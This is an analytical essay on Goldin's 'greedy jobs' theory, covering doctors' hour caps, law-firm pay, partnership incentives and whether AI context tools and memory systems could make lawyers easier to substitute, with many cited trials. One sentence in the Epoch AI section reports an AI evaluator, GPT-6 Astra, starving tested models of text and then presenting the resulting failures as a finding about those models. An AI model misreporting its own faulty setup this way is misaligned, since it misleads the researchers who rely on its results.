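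One reason could be that residency coincides with the years when many women have children. A four-hour cut raised births among female residents by 5% to 15% in California, but Wasserman found no increase in Texas. Factors other than hours also attract women to a specialty. Wasserman cites a study by Ku in which women entering medical school put more emphasis than men on the social side of medicine and less on the technical side. UCLA Anderson Review's *Shorter Workweek Could Help Close the Gender Wage Gap* notes that programmes that already had more women also attracted more new ones after the cap.

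Residents' salaries vary little between specialties, so a surgeon in training earns no premium for long hours. The reward comes after training, in a specialty that pays more and usually demands more time. Denning and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared occupations. A student who rules out surgery because of the hours therefore also gives up a surgeon's higher pay later on.

Wasserman estimates that the movement of women into better-paid specialties could close 11% of the pay gap between male and female doctors. If women earned 24% less than men, this would leave them earning about 21% less, a modest gain from a reform that changed working hours across the profession.

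The cap also differs from a context tool because it was compulsory. Every programme had to find a way to hand over patients, and none could gain an advantage by making its residents work longer. A context tool would make handoffs easier but would leave employers free to keep long hours. Wasserman cites medical research that found the cap had little effect on patients' health, which could mean that handoffs did no harm or that better-rested doctors made up for any harm.

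Surgery remains a greedy job despite the cap. Bellini and Passalacqua (2026) reviewed research on surgeons' working hours and found that excessive hours are common and that the harm to health, family life and careers falls mainly on women and younger surgeons. Goldin had already listed surgeons among those who will always be on call. A surgeon can leave a patient's recovery to a colleague but can't easily hand over halfway through an operation.

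### Pay in specialties that share patients

If handoff costs explain most of the pay gap between male and female doctors, the gap should be small in specialties where doctors can easily cover for one another. Wasserman cites a 2005 study by Sasser that gives this some support. It found that women tended to enter specialties with shorter hours, smaller pay penalties for having children and narrower gender pay gaps.

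Paediatrics seems to contradict it. Most paediatricians are women, and Goldin uses the specialty as an example of doctors pressing for more flexible work. Yet female paediatricians earn on average 76% of what their male colleagues earn, according to American Academy of Pediatrics figures that the UCLA Anderson Review quotes.

The comparison with pharmacy makes that figure weaker evidence against Goldin's theory. Female pharmacists also earned about 76% of what men earned in a year, mostly because they worked shorter weeks, so that ratio is compatible with almost equal hourly pay. If female paediatricians also work much shorter weeks than their male colleagues, handoffs in paediatrics could be easy and the annual gap could still be wide. The average alone can't show whether shorter weeks explain the gap, because it doesn't separate hours from hourly pay.

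Differences in the work could explain part of any remaining gap in hourly pay. Paediatrics includes both general practice and hospital subspecialties, which may pay differently. Doctors who own a practice also receive its profits, as pharmacy owners once did, and Goldin notes that ownership is still common among doctors.

The payment method also affects hourly pay. Fully trained doctors have considerable choice over where they work and how many patients they see. If a practice pays the same fee for every visit, a doctor who spends 30 minutes with each patient earns half as much per hour as one who spends 15, even if either could take over the other's patients without any loss.

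## How far lawyers have become substitutable

Law has one of the best-documented pay premiums for long hours, and in 2014 Goldin saw little sign of it shrinking. She wrote that flexible work had taken off in technology, science and health but was less apparent in the corporate, financial and legal worlds. Her list of sectors where firms were making employees better substitutes for one another included health care, retail, banking and brokerage, but not law. Self-employment had declined among lawyers, as it had among pharmacists.

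### What the Michigan figures measure

The gap in annual earnings between male and female Michigan lawyers is 55 log points, of which differences in hours and weeks worked account for 33. If pay had been proportional to hours, the same difference in working time would have produced a gap of about 25 points, so the extra reward for long hours accounts for at most about 8.

Career history accounts for another 9 points. Fifteen years after graduation, among lawyers working the same hours, each past year of part-time work was associated with about 5% lower pay, and each extra year in the same job with about 2.5% higher pay. A lawyer who has spent ten years at one firm has had time to learn her clients' affairs, so a context tool might reduce her advantage over a newcomer. But she has also had longer to impress the partners, and a tool would not change that.

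The remaining 13-point gap falls below 10 points once Goldin also accounts for who made partner or stayed in a law firm. Markovic and Plickert surveyed full-time lawyers in Texas and also found a gap between men and women, of $35,000 at the median, that neither human capital nor the type of job explained. Excelling at law school raised men's incomes substantially but did not do the same for women's, and handoffs can't easily explain that difference.

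The premium for long hours appeared only between years 5 and 15, as the elasticity of pay with respect to hours rose from 0.76 to 1.34. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that lawyers earn the premium by knowing the details of a case. Associates, salaried lawyers who hope to become partners, read the documents and draft the contracts, and they often know those details better than the partner in charge. Yet large firms pay them by seniority. According to Bloomberg Government's *Latest Associate Pay Raises Reflect Start of ‘Prestige Law’ Era* (2026), the New York firm Milbank announced a scale in June that runs from $235,000 for first-year associates to $455,000 for eighth-years. Two eighth-years get the same base salary even if only one of them understands a client's disputes.

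Among the Michigan lawyers in firms who reported a fee at year 15, those who worked 10% more hours also charged about 4% more per hour. Women charged the same as men who worked the same hours. Clients therefore seem to pay more for the time of lawyers who work long weeks, so the premium doesn't seem to come only from firms' internal rules. But the lawyers with the longest weeks were also more often partners in large firms, so the higher fees could reflect rank, talent or constant availability.

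### Work that lawyers can pass around

Some legal work has become easy to hand over. In document review, contract lawyers hired for a single project sort a client's files for relevance, and one reviewer can finish another's batch. They typically earn an hourly wage, so their pay rises in proportion to their hours, as it does in pharmacy. Unlike pharmacists, however, they are not highly paid, and their wage is far below what an associate makes.

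Large firms also made their associates more interchangeable by putting them on big teams. *Sweatshop*, a history of overwork at Wall Street law firms, describes how a surge in financial deals required hundreds of associates to check them. Elite firms began hiring from second-tier law schools and took on more women and African Americans. The associates' work became "less and less meaningful intellectual piecework", but their hours stayed punishing.

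In Goldin's model, such associates should be able to go home early without losing pay, because colleagues could easily finish their work. Her model leaves out the fixed cost of employing each person. *Gender Gaps in Performance* (Azmat and Ferrer, 2016) cites industry figures for 2006 in which the median associate billed 1,704 hours at a median rate of $200, or about $340,000 a year. Another 100 hours from the same associate would have brought the firm $20,000 with no increase in base salary. Giving those hours to a new part-time colleague would have meant recruiting, training and insuring one more person. A firm that sells time by the hour can therefore profit from long weeks even if handoffs cost nothing.

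The Michigan data only weakly support the reputation of corporate legal departments for better hours. About 27% of lawyers who worked for companies at year 15 worked 55 or more hours a week, compared with 31% in law firms and 12% in government, as calculated from Goldin's figures. About 4% of the company lawyers worked fewer than 35 hours, compared with 7% in law firms. The figures group all the lawyers' corporate jobs together and date from 1997 to 2006, so departments may have changed since.

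The median legal chief at a public company earned $1.2 million, less than most equity partners can make at the leading firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Geopolitical, Tech Risks Fuel Rising Legal Chief Compensation* (2026). Government work offers shorter weeks. Miller (2019), in *Women Did Everything Right. Then Work Got ‘Greedy.’*, describes a married couple, both lawyers, who began at big firms. Ten years later, the wife worked 21 hours a week for New York City.

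Clients can also substitute one firm for another. Thomson Reuters' *The $1,000 barrier* reports that the hundred largest American firms now charge more than $1,000 an hour on average, while others charge about $600. In the second half of 2025, demand grew by 5% at midsize firms and 2% at the largest. This competition may limit what the largest firms charge, but it doesn't help their lawyers work shorter hours.

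### Long hours as a test for partnership

Partners in a law firm share its profits, which weakens each partner's reward for working hard. In a firm of 100 equal partners, one who brings in an extra $100,000 by working harder keeps $1,000 of it. The partners therefore want to promote people who will work hard anyway, but they cannot identify them in an interview.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that firms use billable hours to identify associates who mind long weeks less. Associates who dislike long weeks have a reason to imitate them, because a partnership is worth a few years of long hours. Firms respond by expecting so many hours that imitation isn't worth it. Associates who mind less then have to work longer than they would otherwise choose, and longer than is efficient, to set themselves apart. Data from two large firms support this account, but they are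 a narrow base for a claim about the profession.

Evidence from cities supports the same conclusion. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (2006) reports that young lawyers worked about 50.3 hours a week in larger cities and 48.3 in smaller ones, but that middle-aged male lawyers worked similar hours in both. If demanding clients caused the long weeks, middle-aged lawyers in big cities should work longer too, since they deal with those clients most directly, whereas a contest for promotion would mainly affect the young. However, the comparison uses simple averages, and young lawyers in big cities may be more ambitious to begin with.

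Barlevy and Neal, in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, offer a different reason for heavy workloads. Firms need to find the few associates with the talent to be partners, and associates who handle more work reveal their ability sooner. Firms make the others leave to free places for new candidates. The model explains both long hours and up-or-out rules, under which associates must be promoted or leave.

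In both models, associates would still work long weeks even if handoffs were perfect. A colleague with a context tool could cover an associate's Sunday without any loss to the client, but the associate who accepted the help would look less committed or show the partners less of what she can do. Easier handoffs could shorten those weeks only if firms found another way to choose partners. *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* (Strom, 2024) describes a survey in which more than half of the young associates said they would give up some salary to bill fewer hours.

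AI may also make billed hours a weaker test of who is willing to work weekends, if software drafts in an hour what used to take an associate a weekend. Firms might then look at the quality of an associate's judgement, or expect everyone to handle more cases at once.

### Pay for bringing in clients

Once lawyers become partners, their pay depends less on hours. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Law Firm Partner Compensation Increases by 26% Since 2022* (2024) reports a survey of more than 1,700 American partners, whose average pay was $1.4 million. A partner's hourly rate and *originations*, the revenue from work she brought to the firm, affected pay far more than anything else. Karen Andersen, a co-author of the survey, told Strom that billable hours alone were not associated with significantly higher pay. Over the previous decade, partners' average billing rate had risen by 83% and their average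 billable hours by 2%.

This figure and the Michigan elasticity of 1.34 describe different groups, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Michigan sample ranged from part-time sole practitioners to partners in firms with hundreds of lawyers, and much of its steep rise in pay with hours probably comes from who reached the better-paid positions. Among existing partners, the survey suggests that billing an extra hour does little for pay. That result should be treated with caution because only about 3% of invited partners took part, based on FindLaw's report that 53,587 received invitations.

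Associates begin bringing in new business early. Azmat and Ferrer used a national survey that asked lawyers first admitted to the bar in 2000 about their work in 2006. Men billed 1,826 hours on average and women 1,677. Men also brought in more than twice as much revenue from new clients, a difference of about $30,000. How much lawyers billed was almost unrelated to how much new business they won, so the two measures reflect different abilities.

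Hours billed and new revenue explain a good part of the pay gap between male and female lawyers. Men in the survey earned 18 log points more than women. Personal and firm characteristics accounted for about half of that gap, and the two performance measures for about half of the rest. The two measures also accounted for about 40% of the gender gap in partnership twelve years after law school. Having children under school age affected women's performance differently from men's, and men were keener to become partners. Azmat and Ferrer found no link between the performance gap and explicit discrimination at a lawyer's firm, though they note that ambition and childcare may reflect social norms.

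Origination pay works differently from Goldin's handoff premium. A lawyer who brings in a client gets credit for everything the client pays, including fees for hours that other lawyers bill. Suppose a firm gives a partner 10% of what her clients pay, and one of them pays $5 million a year. She receives $500,000 from that client's fees whether she bills 2,400 hours or 1,500. If a context tool lets colleagues do more of the work, she still receives the $500,000 and has time to find another client. The colleagues are paid for their hours but get no share of the $500,000.

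A partner with loyal clients could therefore work short weeks even now, provided the clients accept her colleagues for most of the work, but lawyers without their own clients cannot. Women partners in the Major, Lindsey & Africa survey had average originations of $2.4 million and earned $1.2 million, while men had average originations of $3.9 million and earned $1.7 million. Better records would give women partners more colleagues to hand work to, but would not bring them new clients.

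Pay plans also affect whether partners want to hand work over. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) describes firms that pay partners by seniority, by a formula, by subjective judgement or by a mixture. Under a formula based on billable hours, which lawyers call "eat what you kill", a partner loses money by giving a task to a colleague. When one firm changed its plan, team leaders passed more billable work to their team members without needing new software.

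### Clients who follow their lawyer

In many industries, an employer can protect its client list by having staff agree not to compete after they leave. But Rule 5.6 of the American Bar Association's model code, which the states have adopted in varying forms, forbids partnership and employment contracts that restrict a lawyer's right to practise after leaving, except as a condition of retirement benefits. The rule protects lawyers' independence and clients' freedom to choose their lawyer.

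Courts have disagreed about a milder restriction, a clause that costs a departing partner money if he competes with his old firm. New York's highest court refused to enforce one in 1989, but California's Supreme Court allowed a reasonable version in 1993. Under either approach, a firm cannot stop the partner from taking clients who want to go.

The rule gives partners a strong outside option. A partner whose clients pay $5 million a year can offer most of that revenue to a rival firm, so her own firm has to pay enough to keep her. A context tool at the old firm does not change this much, because although the firm may keep its records, the client can hire the departing partner and have its file sent to her. Financial advisers are in a weaker position because their contracts can limit contact with old clients.

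Competition for such partners has changed how firms share profits. Under *lockstep*, partners' pay rises with seniority regardless of the business they bring in. *Biglaw's Lockstep Partner Compensation Is Dying* (Rubino, 2026) attributes lockstep's decline to the market for partners who change firms, and cites a report that only one Wall Street firm still seems to use pure lockstep. Many firms now have bonus pools for their top performers.

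The pay gap between partners has widened. Maloney (2024), in *Partner Pay Spread Increases for Top Law Firms Amid Partnership Model Changes*, compared the pay of the highest- and lowest-paid equity partners (those who own a share of the firm) at the hundred American firms with the highest revenue. The average ratio was 9.8 to 1 in 2022 and 10.3 to 1 in 2023. ABA Journal's *More top partners are earning over $40M, including bonuses* gives later ratios of 12.3 to 1 in 2024 and 12 to 1 in 2025.

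This pattern fits the star-worker expectation, but AI can't have started it. *Spread of Partner Pay Widens in Parts of Big Law* (Maloney, 2021) reports that the median ratio at the next hundred firms had already widened from 7.5 to 1 in 2019 to 8 to 1 in 2020. The average at the top firms also stopped rising in 2025, when firms were spending heavily on AI. The sampled firms may differ from year to year, so small changes in the ratios mean little.

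### Billing by the hour in the age of AI

How a firm bills affects whether it gains from better handoffs. Suppose a lawyer taking over a colleague's case needs ten hours to read the file, and a context tool cuts that to one. A firm that bills the client $1,000 an hour for the reading loses $9,000 in fees. A firm working for a fixed price saves nine hours of its lawyers' time. Clients often refuse to pay for a new lawyer's reading, and in those cases an hourly firm also saves the time.

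Most large firms still bill by the hour. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) says that firms and clients "remain locked in hourly billing arrangements" despite heavy investment in AI. This has not hurt firms so far. Billable hours rose by 2.5% in 2025 and technology spending by 9.7%, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026), which summarises the same report. The average firm's profits grew by 13%, according to Legal IT Insider's *Thomson Reuters’ State of the US Legal Market report* (2026).

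If AI were already doing a large share of lawyers' work, billable hours should have fallen unless clients bought much more legal work. Clients did buy more, in the strongest year for demand since the financial crisis, but the report attributes the growth to geopolitical instability. Growth continued into 2026, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) credits higher rates and AI-related work. Despite these figures, AI could still be saving lawyers considerable time on each case.

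From 2007 to 2019, law firms raised their rates two or three times as fast as prices in general rose, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025), which attributes this partly to the specialised nature of the work. Firms would have found such increases much harder to impose if clients had come to see lawyers as interchangeable.

### Hiring and pay for junior lawyers

Junior lawyers do the work that AI can most easily take over, such as research and drafting, where trials have had some success. Several employers now say AI is reducing their intake. MinterEllison was the first major Australian firm to admit it, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). *Because of AI* (Shafir, 2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that half of Israel's large firms expect to cut trainee posts in their March recruitment round, by dozens in total.

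The most replaceable legal workers seem to have lost the most. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) describes an analysis which found that vacancies for paralegals, who assist solicitors but are not qualified as solicitors themselves, had fallen by more than 60% since 2023, while the number of solicitors grew. Vacancies fluctuate much more than employment, and the drop began from a period of busy hiring, so AI may account for only part of it.

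American figures are less dramatic. New law graduates in 2025 found about 2,700 fewer legal jobs than the previous year's class, but Taylor (2026), in *Employment for the Class of 2025*, notes that the class had shrunk by slightly more. Part of the fall was at federal agencies and public interest employers. These figures are also a poor guide to AI's effects, because large firms choose most of their recruits well before graduation. NALP, the association of legal career professionals that collects the data, says employers now start competing for students in their first year.

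According to Above the Law, a December report by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting found that most firms intended to favour experienced associates from other firms over new graduates through 2027. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) describes one firm investing in its existing juniors. The 400 hours equal about a fifth of a typical annual billing target.

Starting pay has held up for those who are hired. The median starting salary at firms with more than 500 lawyers was $225,000 for the class of 2025, according to NALP (2026). More than a dozen firms matched Milbank's higher scale within two weeks, though LawFuel's *A Hundred Days Of Silence* (2026) reports that the largest firms had not followed by September. An employer that can replace juniors with software may hire fewer of them and still pay the usual rate for the best.

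Firms have also become more selective about who shares the profits. At the hundred largest, the number of non-equity partners, who own no share of the firm, rose by nearly 7% in the latest ranking, while the number of equity partners rose by 2%. Profits per equity partner rose by 14%, according to LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026). Higher rates and strong demand could explain all of the profit growth. But if AI makes associates and non-equity partners more productive, the owners would get most of the gain under this structure.

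### Sharing what lawyers know about a case

These surveys track money and headcount, but not how long a lawyer takes to pick up a colleague's case, which is what a context tool should change. Rising technology spending is therefore not evidence of easier handoffs, since a firm could spend its whole technology budget on faster drafting and leave its lawyers as hard to replace as before.

Law firms also can't open every file to every employee. American professional rules generally let lawyers within a firm share a client's information unless the client objects, but firms must often keep a lawyer with a conflict of interest away from a case. A tool that searched all the firm's files would need the same restrictions. A lawyer therefore has fewer possible substitutes than one would expect from the firm's headcount.

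Partners have mixed incentives to share what they know. A partner who earns most of her pay from originations gains when colleagues can do the work, so she has good reason to put contracts, research and the history of each dispute into a shared system. She has much less reason to record how the client's chief executive likes to hear bad news, or which director really makes the decisions, because that knowledge helps her keep the client and the $500,000 that comes with it.

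## How AI tools pass on context and what trials have found

A context tool cannot pass on what a partner keeps in her head. Even if she hides nothing, some of what she knows will be lost before it reaches a colleague, because the tool has to capture, store, retrieve and summarise it, and the colleague has to understand the summary.

### One client's file from Friday to Monday

Suppose the lawyer goes on parental leave on a Friday, and on Monday a colleague has to finish negotiating a supply contract for her client, a manufacturer. He needs to know five things:

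- The chief executive refuses to accept unlimited liability for late payment.
- An odd clause about spare parts in the old contract dates from a fire at the client's factory.
- The client used to insist on settling disputes in court but now prefers arbitration.
- The client is about to sell the factory that needs these supplies.
- The finance director makes the real decisions, although the chief executive does the talking.

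The tool can only use what has been written down or recorded, such as contracts, emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The liability limit appears in a dozen emails, so the tool has it. The client explained the fire on an unrecorded phone call, so the tool has the clause but not the reason for it. The tool also lacks the lawyer's knowledge of who makes the decisions, because she worked that out by watching people in meetings and never wrote it down.

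The firm could record more conversations, but the transcripts would contain mistakes of their own. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, looked for words a model had dropped, changed or added, and for remarks it had credited to the wrong speaker. Misattributing a remark could do real damage in a negotiation, because "we could live with that" means something different from the supplier than from the client.

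Some doctors already use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Every product tested in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* wrote imperfect summaries, and some made far more errors than others. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that a newer, larger model wrote much better notes on intensive care rounds, partly because its notes were longer. But its longest notes also contained more false statements, and longer notes take more time to read.

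Ten years of emails are a lot to reread for every question, so many tools reduce them to short statements. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes how Mem0 uses a language model to extract the important facts from each pair of messages. A second model call compares each new fact with similar stored ones, then adds, updates or deletes facts accordingly. Another system, Supermemory, links a new fact to the older one it changes. The model guesses these links and nobody can check them afterwards, so a wrong link corrupts the history of that fact without anyone noticing. Zep marks a contradicted fact as no longer valid but keeps it, so the colleague could still see that the client once insisted on going to court.

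AI memory systems that store information more tidily can also leave more out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory, mentions a system that accepts only facts in categories its designers chose in advance, which sharply reduces duplicates and contradictions. A law firm's categories would surely include liability limits, but probably not which director to convince.

The client's change of mind about arbitration is harder for the tool to detect because nobody at the client stated it directly. After an expensive defeat in the spring, the chief executive emailed that he never wanted to see a courtroom again. A person would infer the new preference, but AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often miss implicit updates of this kind, according to *PACMI* (2026). A search still brings up the old preference for court because it is highly relevant to a question about disputes.

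Developers have only recently begun to test how AI memory handles facts that change. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains that most memory benchmarks check whether a system can find something from an earlier session. Two benchmarks include changed facts, but they spread the changes over no more than two or three sessions. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a model notices that a new remark has made an old memory obsolete. *PACMI* has its own 300-question test, but the correct answers follow mechanically from known links between facts, so the test is cleaner than a real client file.

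*Always-On Agents* points out that stale and contradictory facts become a bigger problem as the history grows. Among the Michigan lawyers, the pay premium appeared only between five and fifteen years after graduation, so the lawyers who earn the most for being hard to replace are likely to have the longest client histories, which the tools handle worst.

The client has limited news of the factory sale to a few named people until it announces the deal, and the colleague isn't one of them. A tool that enforces the restriction won't tell him about the sale, so he may negotiate a ten-year contract for a factory that the client is about to sell. A tool that builds a single briefing from all the client's files could leak the secret, which would be worse. The lawyer herself could have steered the talks towards a shorter contract without telling anyone why.

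The colleague now has to ask the right questions. Search tools typically look for stored statements that resemble the query in wording or meaning. *Agent Zero Memory* notes that Supermemory can correctly answer a question that depends on several facts only if each fact matches the query on its own. When the colleague asks about liability, he gets the chief executive's limit. He learns about the spare-parts clause only if he thinks to ask about it, whereas a departing colleague would probably have warned him.

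If he does ask, the model may give a made-up reason. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated patient record in which the AI summary attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to the patient's "worsening control" of blood sugar. In fact the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and the blood test had not yet taken place. Similarly, the tool might give a plausible but wrong explanation of the clause in the lawyer's file, such as protection against the supplier's bankruptcy.

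Finally, the colleague has to understand what has been passed on. Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce sell tools that let an AI agent pass a customer to a human employee along with the conversation history or a summary of it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) finds no evidence that any of the three companies' tools checks whether the employee has understood. The I-PASS procedure for doctors included such a check, in which the receiver repeated the main points back.

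The successor could also be an AI agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can update customer records and draft summaries in a user's email. This could solve much of the capture problem for anything that happens on a screen, since the agent would update the file even when staff were busy. But it would also make mistakes in the file. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so a firm would still want somebody to check the entries.

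On Monday the colleague arrives with the correct liability limit, an outdated view of arbitration and a false story about spare parts. He knows nothing about the factory sale or the finance director. Better models should be able to fix the arbitration error and the false story. The other two gaps come from the client's secrecy and from what the lawyer never wrote down. A ten-minute call to her would help with nearly everything, but she is on leave. The need to take such calls is part of what makes jobs greedy.

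### How many errors AI summaries contain

The best figures on the summary step come from hospitals, because doctors already have to write summaries for one another. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared three sets of records of a senior doctor's first ward round with patients who had acute poisoning. Two AI models each wrote one set, and physicians wrote the third.

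| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Invented details | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models invented no more than the physicians did, and omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap between them. The physicians' records averaged more than one error each, so a successor who relies on a human's notes also gets an imperfect account.

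AI did better in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, which covered 100 general medicine admissions. The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay for the next doctor. Physicians revised AI-written and physician-written versions to meet a quality standard, changing on average 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

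The results may differ partly because a hospital course condenses existing notes, while a record of a first ward round has to set out a fresh assessment of the patient. Models should do better when the context is already written down. But the studies also used different measures. A doctor may rewrite a colleague's clumsy but accurate sentence, and may miss an omission in smooth AI prose, so a low share of edits doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate.

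Smaller studies also point to omissions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on a summary tool that hospitals across the United States are adopting. Most comments were favourable. When the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented details, though one summary described a patient's moderate heart valve disease as severe. The sample is very small, and the comments can't be used to calculate an error rate.

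In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, 25 German summaries averaged 2.84 mistakes each. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age, although the model had the patient's date of birth. Ordinary software could easily prevent this mistake by calculating the age in advance. The treatment section was 886 characters long, compared with 2,047 in the physicians' version. Some of the difference may be welcome brevity, but some is probably missing information.

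Omissions are a particular problem for a colleague taking over a case. He can check each statement in a summary against the file, but he can find what is missing only by reading the whole file, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary. These studies also all graded documents, and none followed the next doctor to see whether a missing detail led to a worse decision. The I-PASS study, by contrast, counted harm to patients after a handoff.

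### Trials in which AI spread general skill

The best-known trial of generative AI at work took place in customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a firm that gave its support staff an AI assistant in stages, and compared staff who had it with those still waiting. The study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. Newer and less skilled workers gained the most, and the most skilled gained little. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the average gain at about 14% more issues resolved per hour.

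The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Current models are far more capable, so the 14% is a poor guide to what such a tool would achieve now. The finding about who gained may hold up better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment in customer service at the online retailer Alibaba, describes the earlier results as consistent with AI spreading the practices of more able workers to everyone else. Its own evidence suggests that AI can also disrupt the routines of top performers.

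The AI tools in these cases spread general skill, meaning ways of solving a problem that work for any customer. This still affects how easily one worker can replace another. Suppose an expert resolves three issues an hour and a novice two, so passing the expert's queue to the novice loses a third of the output. If an AI assistant raises the novice to 2.7 and leaves the expert at three, the loss falls to 10%.

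Those figures are invented, and the example suits a call centre much better than a corporate law firm. The novice is a poor substitute because he lacks skill. Those who might cover for the lawyer are experienced colleagues at her firm, who mainly lack knowledge of her client. An assistant that taught them how good lawyers negotiate supply contracts would not tell them about the fire.

AI also spread expertise in a randomised experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, described in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees from research or commercial departments each spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one research and one commercial employee. About half of each group had a GPT-4 tool and an hour's training in using it. Expert judges marked the 550 solutions without knowing how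 each had been produced.

| Working arrangement | Quality compared with people working alone without AI |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 standard deviations |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts the typical solution from one person with AI ahead of about 64% of those from people who worked alone without it. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. AI also supplied some of the knowledge a partner would have brought. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff marketable ones, but with AI that difference disappeared. Employees who rarely develop products gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with AI and almost nothing from working in pairs without it.

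The solutions written with AI were almost 900 words long, compared with about 380 for those written without it, and judges may have rewarded length. People with AI chose the best of their own five ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. The tool seems to have improved their ideas but not their ability to pick the best one.

Nobody in the experiment took over work from anyone else, and each project lasted a day, so there was hardly any private history to pass on. The result could hurt part-time lawyers. If one lawyer with AI does as well as two without it, a firm may put one lawyer on a client where it used to put two. The second lawyer also knew the client when the first was away, so without a good context tool, the remaining lawyer would be harder to replace.

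### Work that depends on house standards

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested whether leading models could do the work of its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from that work, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

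In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding than at picking up patterns from examples. After seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs gave no answer, and then reported those failures as a finding about the models.

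Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The models included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so high scores on general benchmarks were not enough to meet one employer's standards.

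The models' shortfall can't be treated as the value of unwritten context, because the test can't show whether Epoch never wrote down some part of its house style or the models couldn't apply the style they had seen. The cluttered chart looks more like a failure to apply examples. A person on their first day would also get some of these tasks wrong, and the test compared the models with the standard for established employees. Giving the same files to experienced outsiders would help separate the two explanations, because whatever the outsiders also missed would probably be missing from the files.

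Most tests of professional work supply the context that a successor may lack. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, which includes tasks written by practising corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and consultants. Each task comes with instructions, a set of files and applications, and a marking scheme. Many of the files are irrelevant, so the model has to search, as a successor would, but the task's author has made sure that the answer can be found there. A high score on the legal tasks would show that a model can use a well-kept file, but not that it could take over from a lawyer who left an incomplete one.

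### Taking over somebody else's unfinished work

None of these trials had one person take over another's client or case midway, so none measured Goldin's δ, the share of output lost in a handoff. In the closest experiment, *Handoff Debt* (2026), one AI agent stopped partway through a programming task and another took over. Some successors saw only the project's code, while others also received the full record of what the first agent had done.

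When both agents used the Qwen model, successors that saw only the code solved 46.4% of 181 tasks. Those with the full record solved 52.5%, or 11 more tasks, a difference that may be partly due to chance. The record reduced effort much more. The typical successor took 99 steps without it and 41 with it, and processed half as much text. Without the record, successors therefore spent more than half their effort rediscovering what the first agent had already found.

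The saving also appeared with successors that used two other models, Gemma and Devstral. The best format, whether the raw record, a summary or structured notes, depended on the successor. It may also vary between people, since a colleague who has met the client may need a page of changes, while a stranger may need the whole history.

Programming agents are close to an ideal case for a tool that passes on context, because the record contains everything the first agent did and no client would rather keep dealing with that agent. Lawyers leave a much less complete record of their work. It may become fuller as they do more of their drafting and research with AI, because their instructions to the model and its successive drafts would record some of the options they considered and rejected.

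*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) studied workers who juggled several tasks in a controlled setting and wrote reports for whoever would take over, while software logged the actual state of each task. The study estimated that an AI system that checked the reports against the logs produced more useful handover notes than either source alone. The system also introduced much less misinformation than a language model that only summarized the same material.

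The workers' own reports contained strategy that the system's measures did not capture, so the study recommends that AI reconstruct the current state and people add their intentions and warnings. That is sensible, but the departing worker still has to write something. The usefulness scores are estimates of how much the notes reveal about each task, since nobody had yet used the notes to resume the work.

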